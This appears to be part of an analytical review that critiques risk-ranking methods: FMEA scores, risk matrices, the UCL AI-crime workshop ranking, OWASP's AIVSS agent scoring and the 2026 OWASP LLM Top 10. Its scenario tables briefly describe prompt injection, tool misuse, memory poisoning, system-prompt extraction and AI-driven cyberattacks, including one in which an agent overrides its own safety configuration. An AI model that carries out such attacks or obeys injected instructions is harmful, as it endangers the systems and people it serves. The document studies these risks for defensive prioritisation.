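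The drawback is that even the smallest difference in severity outweighs both frequency and detectability. A risk coded 511, which rarely happens and is easy to detect, ranks above one coded 455, which is almost as severe, happens all the time and is impossible to detect. Barsalou (2022) reports in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that a newer standard replaces the RPN with a rating called "action priority".

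Krisper objects to the non-detection factor because making a hazard easier to detect can greatly reduce its RPN without making the hazard itself any smaller. The usual answer is that a fault caught in time does no harm, but detection should lower a risk's priority only if somebody can still act on the warning. The answer is therefore reasonable for a car part that the factory can replace, but less so for an agency that discovers a problem with an AI supplier after signing a long contract.

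### Risk matrices and their defenders

Risk matrices, which rate hazards on a grid of frequency and severity, have similar problems even though they don't require multiplying ratings. Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Two users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because both the inputs and the results need interpretation.

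Cox warned that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when severe risks are rare. For example, suppose that severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with a severity of 0.2 has a frequency of 0.55. It gets a "medium" rating because one of the two is high, but their product is only 0.11. A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 gets a "low" rating, though its product is 0.14. Every "medium" risk here has a smaller product than every "low" one.

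Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested whether a risk matrix would rate smaller risks above larger ones, using data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 between severity and frequency, but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category. It reversed the order only when the researchers added four artificial data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. However, its "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions rather than drive them.

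That is only modest support for matrices. The "true" risks in the test also depended on judgment, because the researchers chose the severity values. They rated HIV 1,000 times as severe as the Epstein-Barr virus, but Epstein-Barr is so common among donors that its calculated risk was 900 times that of HIV. A higher severity value for HIV could have changed which ratings counted as correct.

Occurrence and severity are positively correlated in the UAE scores (about 0.55, or 0.14 without privacy, which is high on both), so Cox's worst case, a negative correlation, doesn't apply. The uneven steps on the occurrence scale are still a good reason to reject this ranking.

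Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) defend the RPN more carefully in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, which covers proton therapy, a form of radiation treatment for cancer. They accept that multiplying ordinal scores has no strict justification, and they cite a study in which RPNs differed by a factor of ten even among experienced assessors. They still use the RPN to compare three ways of checking a treatment plan, scoring 44 failure modes first without any checks and then with each kind of check. Checks based on the treatment machine's log files lower the total RPN by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7%, and a second dose calculation by 8.5%.

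In their view, this use requires only that assessors apply the same scoring rules throughout and that readers look at broad patterns rather than the ranks of single failures. That limit is sensible, but the percentages still depend on the spacing between points on each scale. A different spacing could plausibly swap the order of the two leading methods, though the third is far enough behind that its place looks safer. This defence doesn't cover the UAE study, which ranks single risks and treats differences of a few points as meaningful.

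### A newer ranking for production planning

Duran (2026), in *Analysis of risks related to the use of artificial intelligence*, ranked nine risks of using AI to plan and control factory production. Fourteen academics in Turkey rated each risk on a five-word scale from "very low" to "very high". Duran converted the words into triangular fuzzy numbers, averaged them, and separately multiplied the three lower values, the three middle values, and the three upper values. The final score is the average of the three products and requires no if-then rules.

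| Risk | Lower to upper product | Final score | Middle product alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 77–541 | 289 | 251 |
| Lack of explainability | 51–462 | 234 | 188 |
| Algorithmic bias | 51–439 | 225 | 184 |
| User adoption and skills | 42–423 | 212 | 171 |
| Ethics and compliance | 40–404 | 201 | 160 |
| Data quality | 39–393 | 196 | 156 |
| Operational continuity | 28–355 | 172 | 132 |
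| Outdated models | 28–336 | 163 | 126 |
| System integration | 14–268 | 123 | 87 |

The middle products are what an ordinary RPN would give if the five words stood for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. They produce the same order, so the fuzzy numbers made no difference to the ranking. Duran uses fuzzy numbers partly because very different risks can share an RPN, but they don't solve this problem. Severity and occurrence use the same fuzzy numbers, so a severe but rare risk still ties with a mild but common one if their severity and occurrence ratings are swapped and they are equally hard to detect.

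Most of the width of the range for system integration comes from the conversion table. Duran interprets this relatively wide range as a sign that the participants disagreed, but the range would have been 27 to 343 even if all 14 academics had answered "medium" to every question.

Security ranked first in both studies, but integration ranked second in the UAE and last in Turkey. The UAE experts gave integration an average occurrence score of 7, their second highest, whereas the Turkish academics gave it the lowest occurrence score of their nine risks. Duran suggests that the academics saw integration as a one-off technical problem that standards and gradual introduction could solve. Duran chose academics because practitioners would judge from the particular tools and suppliers they knew. That may have made the answers more general, but it left out the people most likely to know how often integration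 fails.

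## Ranking AI-enabled crimes on four criteria

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) reports how 31 participants ranked crimes at a two-day workshop on AI and future crime, which University College London (UCL) held in February 2019. Duran's panel consisted only of academics, but these participants were 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and other parts of government, and 7 people from companies. They looked up to 15 years ahead and considered crimes that the organisers had collected from research papers, news reports and fiction, or had thought of themselves.

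Each crime was rated on four criteria. Harm is the damage to victims or to society. Profit is how far the crime achieves the criminal's aim, which may be to make money, spread terror or ruin someone's reputation. Achievability is how feasible the crime is, given the available technology and the data or engineering it requires. "Defeatability", despite its name, is how hard the crime is to stop. A higher score on any of the four raises a crime's priority.

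The organisers asked participants to judge each criterion separately, for instance by rating harm on the assumption that the crime succeeded, but participants didn't always do so. They gave evading AI-based police detection low scores for harm and profit partly because they doubted it was achievable.

### Sorting crimes into a bell-shaped grid

The participants worked in six groups and used a simplified form of Q-sorting, a technique associated with the psychologist William Stephenson. Each group had one grid per criterion, with 16 squares in seven columns. They wrote the crimes on sticky notes, placed them in the squares, and moved them around as new crimes came up. The organisers later gave each column a score:

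| Column score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With free scoring, a cautious group can give nearly every crime a 6 or 7 out of 10, which hardly ranks them. The grid prevents this. Rodrigues, Lopes and Varela (2023), in *Q-Sort*, argue that forcing the distribution reduces answers at the midpoint and makes people compare each item with the others. The grid also removes differences in strictness between groups, because every full grid averages zero. Groups can then spend their time on the extremes instead of arguing over the order of the middle four crimes.

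The grid records how harmful each crime is relative to the others, but not how harmful it is in absolute terms. Researchers who used Q-sorting in *Understanding conservationists' perspectives on the new‐conservation debate* likewise told respondents that the method measures agreement with each statement relative to the rest. A set of 16 catastrophic crimes would produce the same harm scores as a set of 16 trivial ones. Only one crime can score +3, even if five are equally harmful, and a crime a thousand times as harmful as the runner-up would score only one point higher.

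The shape of the grid matters less for the usual purpose of Q-sorting, which is to find people who share a point of view. Cottle and McKeown (1980), in *The Forced-Free Distinction in Q Technique*, arranged 45 statements into 16 distributions of different shapes, keeping the statements in roughly the same order. A factor analysis, which looks for common patterns among sorts, grouped all 16 together, including one with every statement at one of the two extremes. The London team instead averaged the column scores, so its result depends directly on how far apart the columns are.

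### From six sets of grids to one order

Caldwell and colleagues merged crimes they considered similar enough, such as drone swarms and autonomous attack drones, and averaged each crime's column scores across the groups. They then rescaled the averages so that each criterion had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

This rescaling hides how far the groups agreed. The scores in a full grid have a standard deviation of 1.58. The averages would keep that spread if all six groups filled in identical grids, but it would fall to about 0.65 if they placed the crimes at random, because high and low scores would mostly cancel. Rescaling sets both spreads to 1, so a criterion on which the groups barely agreed would count as much as one on which they agreed completely. The team reported the spread between groups but says it had too little data to analyse the variation in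 detail.

It's also unclear how many crimes each group placed. Caldwell and colleagues refer to 18 categories but describe 20, and University College London's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) also gives the number as 20. Neither number fits into 16 squares, so each group presumably left some crimes out. If so, a crime's position depended partly on which others its group included.

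The team combined the four criteria as follows:

score = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

Achievability plus difficulty of defeat represents the likelihood that the crime succeeds, and harm plus profit represents its impact. The lower of the two sums is the crime's overall score, so a crime ranks high only if both sums are high. The formula is compensatory within each sum, where a high value can offset a low one, but not between the sums. Suppose one crime scores 1.5 for harm, 1.0 for profit, −1.5 for achievability and 0.5 for difficulty of defeat, and another scores 0.3 on all four criteria. Adding all four values would rank the first crime higher, with 1.5 against 1.2. The formula ranks it lower, with −1.0 against 0.6, because its likelihood is low.

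This keeps a nearly impossible risk from ranking high on severity alone. Finally, the team sorted the crimes into eight levels, again in a rough bell shape, to avoid false precision.

### What came out

Six crimes ranked high, with audio and video impersonation ("deepfakes") at the top. The table gives their positions on each criterion in words.

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat |
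|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | High, but the lowest of its four | High | High |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Slightly above average | High | High | High |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower than its other three | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Fairly low | High |
| AI-written fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

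The middle group contains military robots, fraudulent "AI" products, data poisoning, learning-based cyberattacks, attack drones, tricking face recognition, market manipulation, and "online eviction", or shutting somebody out of essential online services. The low group contains exploiting biased algorithms, burglar robots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, stalking and, last of all, forgery of art or music.

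Only impersonation scored high on all four criteria. Driverless vehicles ranked high overall even though the participants thought they would be fairly easy to stop with the barriers and traffic restrictions that cities already use against ordinary vehicles. Blackmail also ranked high, despite scoring only average on harm.

The crimes in the middle group had the most uneven scores across the four criteria. Market manipulation scored high for harm and profit but low for achievability, because simulating a market is extremely hard and trading on that scale is very expensive. Data poisoning had the same pattern because trusted data is hard to tamper with, which is much the same reason it ranked low in the Ben-Gurion and NEC study. Fraudulent AI products had nearly the opposite pattern, since almost anyone can sell a product that doesn't work, but buyers can protect themselves by checking. A police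 chief who saw only the "medium" rating would not know which of these crimes could become a serious threat after one technical advance.

The harm scores also seem to reflect how many people a crime affects at least as much as how badly it affects each victim, so a ranking by severity for the victim would have looked quite different. AI-assisted stalking scored low on harm because each case affects one person, although Caldwell and colleagues call such crimes extremely damaging. They observe that participants generally worried more about crimes that could operate at scale.

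The news may also have influenced the participants. During the workshop, a story broke about a text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release, and fake news scored above average for achievability. Being difficult to defeat raises a crime's rank here, although the team suggests that harmful crimes that are easy to defeat may be the best targets for intervention. Identifying those targets would require a separate list.

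### Harm, profit and equal weights

The definition of profit overlaps with harm because it counts harm and terror as possible criminal aims. Suppose a terrorist attack and a fraud each score 1 for harm. The attack may also score 1 for profit, since harm was its purpose, while the fraud scores 0 because it earns little. The attack's impact is then 2 and the fraud's is 1, although the victims are equally badly off. The formula limits the effect of this double counting, since the extra point counts only if likelihood is at least as high as impact.

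Harm and profit tended to go together. Caldwell and colleagues describe both for 14 of the 20 crimes, and in ten of these both are high or both are low. The exceptions are driverless vehicles, phishing, blackmail and fake news, which all rank in the top six.

If the team had dropped profit and compared harm alone with the average of the two likelihood criteria, phishing would probably have fallen, because its harm was only slightly above average and profit raised its impact score. Fake news would probably have risen, because its low profit lowered its impact score. Profit arguably belongs with the likelihood criteria, since a criminal's gain affects how many people will attempt the crime but isn't a further harm to society.

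The formula gives equal weight to the two criteria in each sum, which matters most for crimes that score high on one and low on the other. Suppose driverless vehicles score 1.2 for achievability and −0.8 for difficulty of defeat (invented numbers that fit the description), for a likelihood sum of 0.4. If difficulty of defeat counts twice as much as achievability, with the same total weight, the sum falls to −0.3. If achievability counts twice as much, it rises to 1.1. A city could reasonably prefer the weights that give −0.3 if it already has barriers, but might not if it has none.

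Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) found in *Ratings and rankings* that the stated weights in composite indices hardly ever match the variables' real importance, partly because the variables are correlated. In the London formula, a correlation of 0.6 between harm and profit would give their sum a standard deviation of 1.79, compared with 1.41 for two uncorrelated criteria. Impact would then have more influence at the bottom of the list, where very low sums decide the score, and likelihood would have more influence at the top. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge not knowing how to weight the four criteria, and call their approach "only broadly indicative".

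### How achievability scores age

The ranking, published in 2020, uses judgments from early 2019. Achievability can change as soon as somebody releases a new tool, while harm to a victim changes slowly.

Learning-based cyberattacks are the clearest example. Attacks in 2019 were usually either tailored to one target or crude and automated. The participants imagined AI that would combine the two by probing many systems in parallel for their particular weaknesses. They considered such attacks harmful and profitable but were less sure they were achievable, which probably explains the medium rank.

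By late 2026, attackers were using tools much like this, but built on large language models. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. An operator sets a goal, and the software plans the steps, runs the tools, reads the results and chooses the next step against many targets at once, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks. In one campaign, attackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. Four of Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted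 Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), but victims may be more likely to notice and report a successful attack.

A panel sorting the crimes today would surely have less doubt about achievability. That alone could move cyberattacks up the list, even with the same weights and formula, because their sum for likelihood was probably lower than their sum for harm and profit. Raising the likelihood sum could increase their score, but only up to the sum for harm and profit.

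The panel would also have to reconsider difficulty of defeat, on which the evidence is mixed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which sent someone to the 2019 workshop, has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the agency says the tools are noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. One of its technology chiefs nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

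A crime can also become less achievable. *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* describes a similar expert exercise in which participants didn't rate Ponzi schemes and fraudulent coin offerings as particularly feasible, although researchers had written about them more than any other scam. That research may have made the scams harder to carry out, or at least made them seem harder.

Repeating the Q-sort would update the ranking but could not show whether AI-enabled crime in general had become easier. If cyberattacks, impersonation and phishing all became ten times easier, they could stay in the same columns, and the average achievability score would still be zero. To track such a change, a panel would also need a fixed scale, with levels such as "only a state could do this" and "an amateur could do this with free software".

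## A scoring formula for security risks of AI agents

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software flaws. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is a formula that uses fixed scales to score the security risks of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through software tools, for example by sending emails or running code. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It was still current in mid-2026, according to the security company Spektion.

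### A base score and ten factors

AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way to rate flaws in ordinary software. CVSS gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10, calculated from answers about how an attacker gets in and what damage follows. OWASP then raises this score according to what the agent can do. For example, a flaw that exposes a database is worse in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool.

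Assessors score ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column gives OWASP's scores for an agent that runs a city's water treatment.

| Factor | Scores 1 if | Water agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in critical or live systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools | 1 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its plans and tools | 0.5 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 |
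| Non-determinism | Its actions vary widely and guardrails are weak | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Its memory lasts from one session to the next | 0.5 |
| Identity | It can take on different roles and permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 1 |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

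The formula has two steps:

uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

B is the base score and F is the sum of the ten factors. T, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if the flaw is theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation. The defaults are 0.97 for T and 1 for M.

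In the water example, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds the agent false readings, and the agent shuts off the city's supply. The base score is 6.9 and the factors sum to 7.5, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26. The total is 9.16, or 9.2 after rounding. OWASP uses the CVSS severity bands, in which 9.0 and above is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and below 4.0 is low.

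CVSS rates damage to computer systems, so its base score for cutting off a city's water is in the medium band, which seems low. It has a separate measure for physical safety, but that measure doesn't change the score.

The critical rating also depends on generous factor scores. OWASP gives a full point for self-modification because the agent overrides its own safety configuration, but the scoring guide assigns only 0.5 to an agent that changes its own configuration. OWASP gives another full point for multi-agent interaction because the agent coordinates with "downstream physical infrastructure systems", which do not sound much like a swarm of agents. Scoring both factors at 0.5 lowers the result to 8.9, which is rated high.

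### The ten scores

OWASP scores one scenario for each of its ten core risks:

| Risk | Scenario | Base | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | Attacker takes over the agent that directs the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain | Open-source library contains hidden malicious code | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
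| Access control violation | Agent keeps administrator rights from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | One message sends a chain of agents into error | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | Deepfake agent extorts a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems | False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | Insider poisons a public relations agent's database | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
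| Untraceability | Faulty logs make an incident impossible to reconstruct | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | Gradual prompting makes an assistant inaccurate | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

(Supply chain leads access control by 0.03 before rounding.)

OWASP says that the uplift can significantly reshuffle the order of the base scores. In its own examples, a hundred factor scores break the tie for first place and put cascading failures ahead of impersonation, and the rest of the order stays the same. With the default multipliers, the formula is equivalent to

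10 − AIVSS = (10 − B) × (1 − 0.097F)

The base score mostly determines the order of the risks. Each base score is some distance below 10, and the factors shrink that distance. The starting distances range from 0.6 to 7.9, a ratio of 13, while the term that shrinks them varies by a factor of less than 5.

The formula adds the uplift to the base score instead of multiplying by it, although OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier". A flaw with a base score of 0, meaning no damage, would therefore get 9.7 in an agent with all ten factors at 1, whereas multiplying would leave it at 0.

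The mitigation factor limits how severe a flaw's rating can be. With partial mitigation, no flaw can score above 8.3, so none can be critical. With strong mitigation, the maximum is 6.7, which is medium. Strong mitigation would lower the water example to 6.1, below its base score, even though OWASP calls the base score a floor. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor for strong mitigation provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments.

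### What changed from version 0.5

In version 0.5, released in 2025, OWASP averaged the base score and the factor sum:

AIVSS = (B + F) / 2 × T

With the 2026 inputs, this gives the water example a score of (6.9 + 7.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.98, which rounds to 7.0. The published 2025 score was 5.8 because the team gave the agent a factor sum of 5.0 rather than 7.5. Of the rise from 5.8 to 9.2, about 1.2 points therefore come from the new factor scores and 2.2 from the new formula.

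The next table applies both formulas to both years' inputs. The factors differ slightly between the years because the language interface replaced goal-driven planning in 2026.

| Risk | 2026 inputs, new formula | 2026 inputs, old formula | 2025 inputs, new formula | 2025 inputs, old formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 10.0 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Tool misuse | 9.9 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
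| Supply chain | 9.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| Access control violation | 9.7 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Cascading failures | 9.4 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Identity impersonation | 9.3 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Critical systems | 9.2 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Memory manipulation | 8.9 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Untraceability | 8.3 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Goal manipulation | 7.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

With the 2026 inputs, the new formula's only change to the ranking is to move supply chain risk past access control, by 0.03. With the 2025 inputs, it moves supply chain risk from eighth place to fourth, almost level with third. The 2025 team had given this risk a base score of 9.3 but a factor sum of only 1.0, and averaging the two pulled its score down to 5.0. The new formula can't score an unmitigated flaw below its base score.

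OWASP also changed its assessment of the factors. In 2025 it argued that the agent was the victim of an ordinary software attack, which the agent's abilities hardly made worse. In 2026 it gave essentially the same attack a factor sum of 6.5, partly because the attacker inherits the agent's identity and the bad library may spread to other agents. Both views are defensible, but their scores differ by more than half the scale.

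The new formula changes the severity bands much more than the ranking. With the 2026 inputs, it raises nine of the ten risks by one band, so seven are rated critical instead of one. A company that sets repair deadlines by band would have far more urgent work, even though no agent had become less safe.

The 2025 scores are also poor evidence for the 2025 ranking. OWASP wrote that it had "adjusted" the factor sums "to align with the specified risk ranking", so the ranking partly determined the scores.

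### Ten equal weights

Each factor has a weight of one tenth. An agent that runs powerful tools without human approval, and scores 0 on everything else, therefore gets the same uplift as one that has a long memory and poor logs but can't act alone or change anything, even though the first seems far more dangerous.

The AIVSS team defended version 0.5's equal split between base score and factors as a deliberate decision to treat the flaw and its setting as equally important, and said it wanted to avoid "complex, opaque weightings". It didn't separately justify giving the ten factors equal weights. *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, a proposal-stage version of the system, uses weights of 0.25 for base metrics, 0.45 for AI-specific metrics and 0.30 for impact, so the project's contributors have not settled on one set of weights.

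Version 0.8 includes a table of the factors that matter most for each risk (for example, autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse), but the formula doesn't use the table. Opacity scores 1 in all ten examples and autonomy scores 1 in nine, so neither helps much to distinguish the risks.

If autonomy and tools each get a quarter of the weight and the other eight factors share the remaining half, the first four risks keep their ranks. Cascading failures drop from fifth to seventh, and the score for goal manipulation falls from 7.1 to 5.9, which moves it from high to medium. The factors raise the score most when a flaw's base score is low. Under equal weights, one full point on a factor adds 0.77 to the score for goal manipulation but only 0.06 to the score for tool misuse.

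### Severity bands and decision trees

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and advises against averaging them across flaws. It says assessors should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. Under that rule, the ten core risks form two groups, seven critical and three high, with no meaningful order within either group.

The warning covers the final scores but not the arithmetic behind them, which has the same problem as failure mode scoring because it treats ordinal factor scores as quantities and adds them up. Bands hide this problem without removing it, because each band begins at a particular number. Memory manipulation scores 8.9 and the water example 9.2, so they fall into different bands even though the gap is as small as the one OWASP says to ignore. Half a point more on any one factor would make memory manipulation critical, and half a point less would make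 goal manipulation medium.

OWASP is also working on a decision tree, in which a series of answers leads to an action. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, has a version for AIVSS with four outcomes (defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate). One of its questions is whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. As a hypothetical example, a flaw under active attack in an agent that acts without approval could lead to "immediate", while a theoretical flaw in a read-only agent could lead to "defer".

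A tree of this kind avoids the arithmetic because its designers choose an outcome for each combination of answers instead of deciding, for example, whether autonomy is worth twice as much as memory. But with four questions and three possible answers to each, they have 81 outcomes to choose. These choices involve the same value judgments as weights, though people can inspect and dispute them one at a time. The tree also can't rank two flaws that both lead to "immediate".

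OWASP intends the tree to translate AIVSS severity bands into decisions about repairs. If the tree takes a band as an input, its decisions will still depend on the doubtful arithmetic that produced the band. Using the original answers as inputs instead would avoid this.

### One flaw or a whole class of risks

AIVSS is better suited to comparing flaws in particular systems than to ranking kinds of risk. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) scores threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, with separate scores for different arrangements of agents. The method suits this task because its factors describe a real design. However, the scores depend on which version of the formula is used. The paper uses the 2025 version, and one threat with a base score of 8.9 gets 6.3, which implies a factor sum of 4. Version 0.8 would give the same threat 9.3, moving it from medium to critical.

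The score for a whole class depends on which scenario represents it. Tool misuse ranks second and goal manipulation last, but both scenarios begin with an attacker feeding instructions to an agent. In the tool misuse scenario, the agent has code tools and infects internal systems, while in the goal manipulation scenario it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP's descriptions of goal manipulation include much worse outcomes, such as an agent handing over control of a bank customer's account. If goal manipulation kept its own factor scores but used the base score from the tool misuse scenario, it would get 9.8 and rank third.

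Experts who judge the classes directly rank goal manipulation much higher than the formula does. When OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025, they ranked access control violations first, closely followed by critical systems and goal manipulation. They ranked cascading failures, fifth by score, near the bottom. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) also lists "Agent Goal Hijack" first, but OWASP says this separate list derives largely from the same risk categories and isn't independent confirmation.

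The average ranks of the ten risks in the survey differed by at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP sees these small differences as support for a formula with several factors, but averages can also be close because people disagree and their rankings cancel out.

To rank classes of risk, assessors would need to score many scenarios for each class and know how common each scenario is. The threat multiplier only records whether an exploit exists and whether attackers are using it, so an attack seen once gets the same multiplier as one seen every day.

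## Combining expert votes with incident data in the OWASP list of language model risks

OWASP's main AI list now accounts for how often attacks happen, unlike its agent formula. The list, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, ranks security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), such as customer service chatbots and coding assistants. OWASP based the order in the first two editions entirely on practitioners' judgment. For the third, released in August 2026, it combined a practitioner vote with a count of recorded incidents.

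The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to process the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to categorize, according to the software security company ReversingLabs. The expert vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the list document at length, gives the same figures. The press release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) mentions "thousands" of incidents but no weights.

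| Risk | What can go wrong | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text the model reads makes it behave in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data, trade secrets or passwords leak out | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is unsafe | 3 | 4 |
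| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data that shapes the model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Heavy use runs up huge costs or stops the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or software act on a false but credible answer | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract the model's hidden instructions | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document store the model searches leaks data or supplies bad material | 8 | 9 |
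| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

(The 2025 edition called hidden context exposure "system prompt leakage".)

Three risks rose, one fell to the bottom, and the other six kept their relative order. Supply chain and poisoning, for example, each dropped one place only because excessive agency moved above them.

### How prompt injection kept first place

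The rankings from votes and incidents differed most obviously on prompt injection. Practitioners put it first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

Whether prompt injection survives a 25% weight for incidents depends on what OWASP averaged, and neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti says whether it was ranks or scores. Suppose it was ranks, and that prompt injection came 12th on incidents. Its average would be

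0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

According to Invicti, disclosure is the entry on which votes and incidents fully agree. If it ranks second on both, its average rank is 2, which puts it first overall. Prompt injection would lose the lead once incidents had a weight above 1/11, or about 9%. Even if it ranked 11th on incidents, just outside the top ten, the threshold would be only 10%.

Averaging ranks therefore probably wasn't the rule. Scores can give a different result because they preserve the size of a lead. In this illustration, all the scores are invented and run from 0 to 100:

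| | Vote score | Incident score | Total at 25% incidents | Total at 30% incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 90 | 10 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Disclosure | 70 | 60 | 67.5 | 67.0 |

If prompt injection leads a rival by a points in the vote and trails it by b points on incidents, it loses to that rival when the incident weight exceeds

w = a / (a + b)

Here a is 20 and b is 50, so the limit is about 29%. If prompt injection had scored 85 instead of 90 in the vote, the limit would be 23%, and disclosure would have ranked first in a weighted average with 25% for incidents. At that weight, prompt injection stays first only if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents.

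OWASP could also have adjusted the ranking by hand. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 weighting determines every final rank, which would rule out manual adjustment. But Invicti says prompt injection still ranks first mainly because of a "defense effect", meaning that good defences keep its incident count low. If the formula alone set the order, this effect might explain why OWASP gave incidents a low weight, but not directly why prompt injection came first.

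### Defences and missing incidents

The argument for a defence effect is simple. Companies know about prompt injection and spend money on stopping it, so fewer successful attacks end up in public databases. The number of records depends on three things:

records = attempts × share that succeed × share that somebody reports

Suppose attackers make 20,000 injection attempts, defences stop 99% of them, and victims report a tenth of the rest. That leaves 20 records. If 1,000 false answers cause harm and people report a tenth of those, misinformation has 100 records, five times as many. If the defences stopped only 90% of the injections, there would be 200 records, twice as many as for misinformation. (These numbers are invented too.)

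A low incident count is therefore poor evidence that a company could safely drop its defences. Incident counts are better evidence of which risks still cause harm despite those defences. The cloud security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that votes reflect what practitioners worry about, while incidents show what has caused harm. A company deciding where to keep spending needs risks ranked as if its existing defences were absent, while one deciding where to spend more needs them ranked with those defences in place, and the blended list is not clearly either kind of ranking.

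Defences are a plausible explanation for the low count, but the count doesn't prove it, because a rare attack and a common attack that companies usually stop can leave the same number of records. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, also says that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. That fits a low count only if other defences prevent many of the incidents, for example by limiting what a model can do after an attacker has fooled it.

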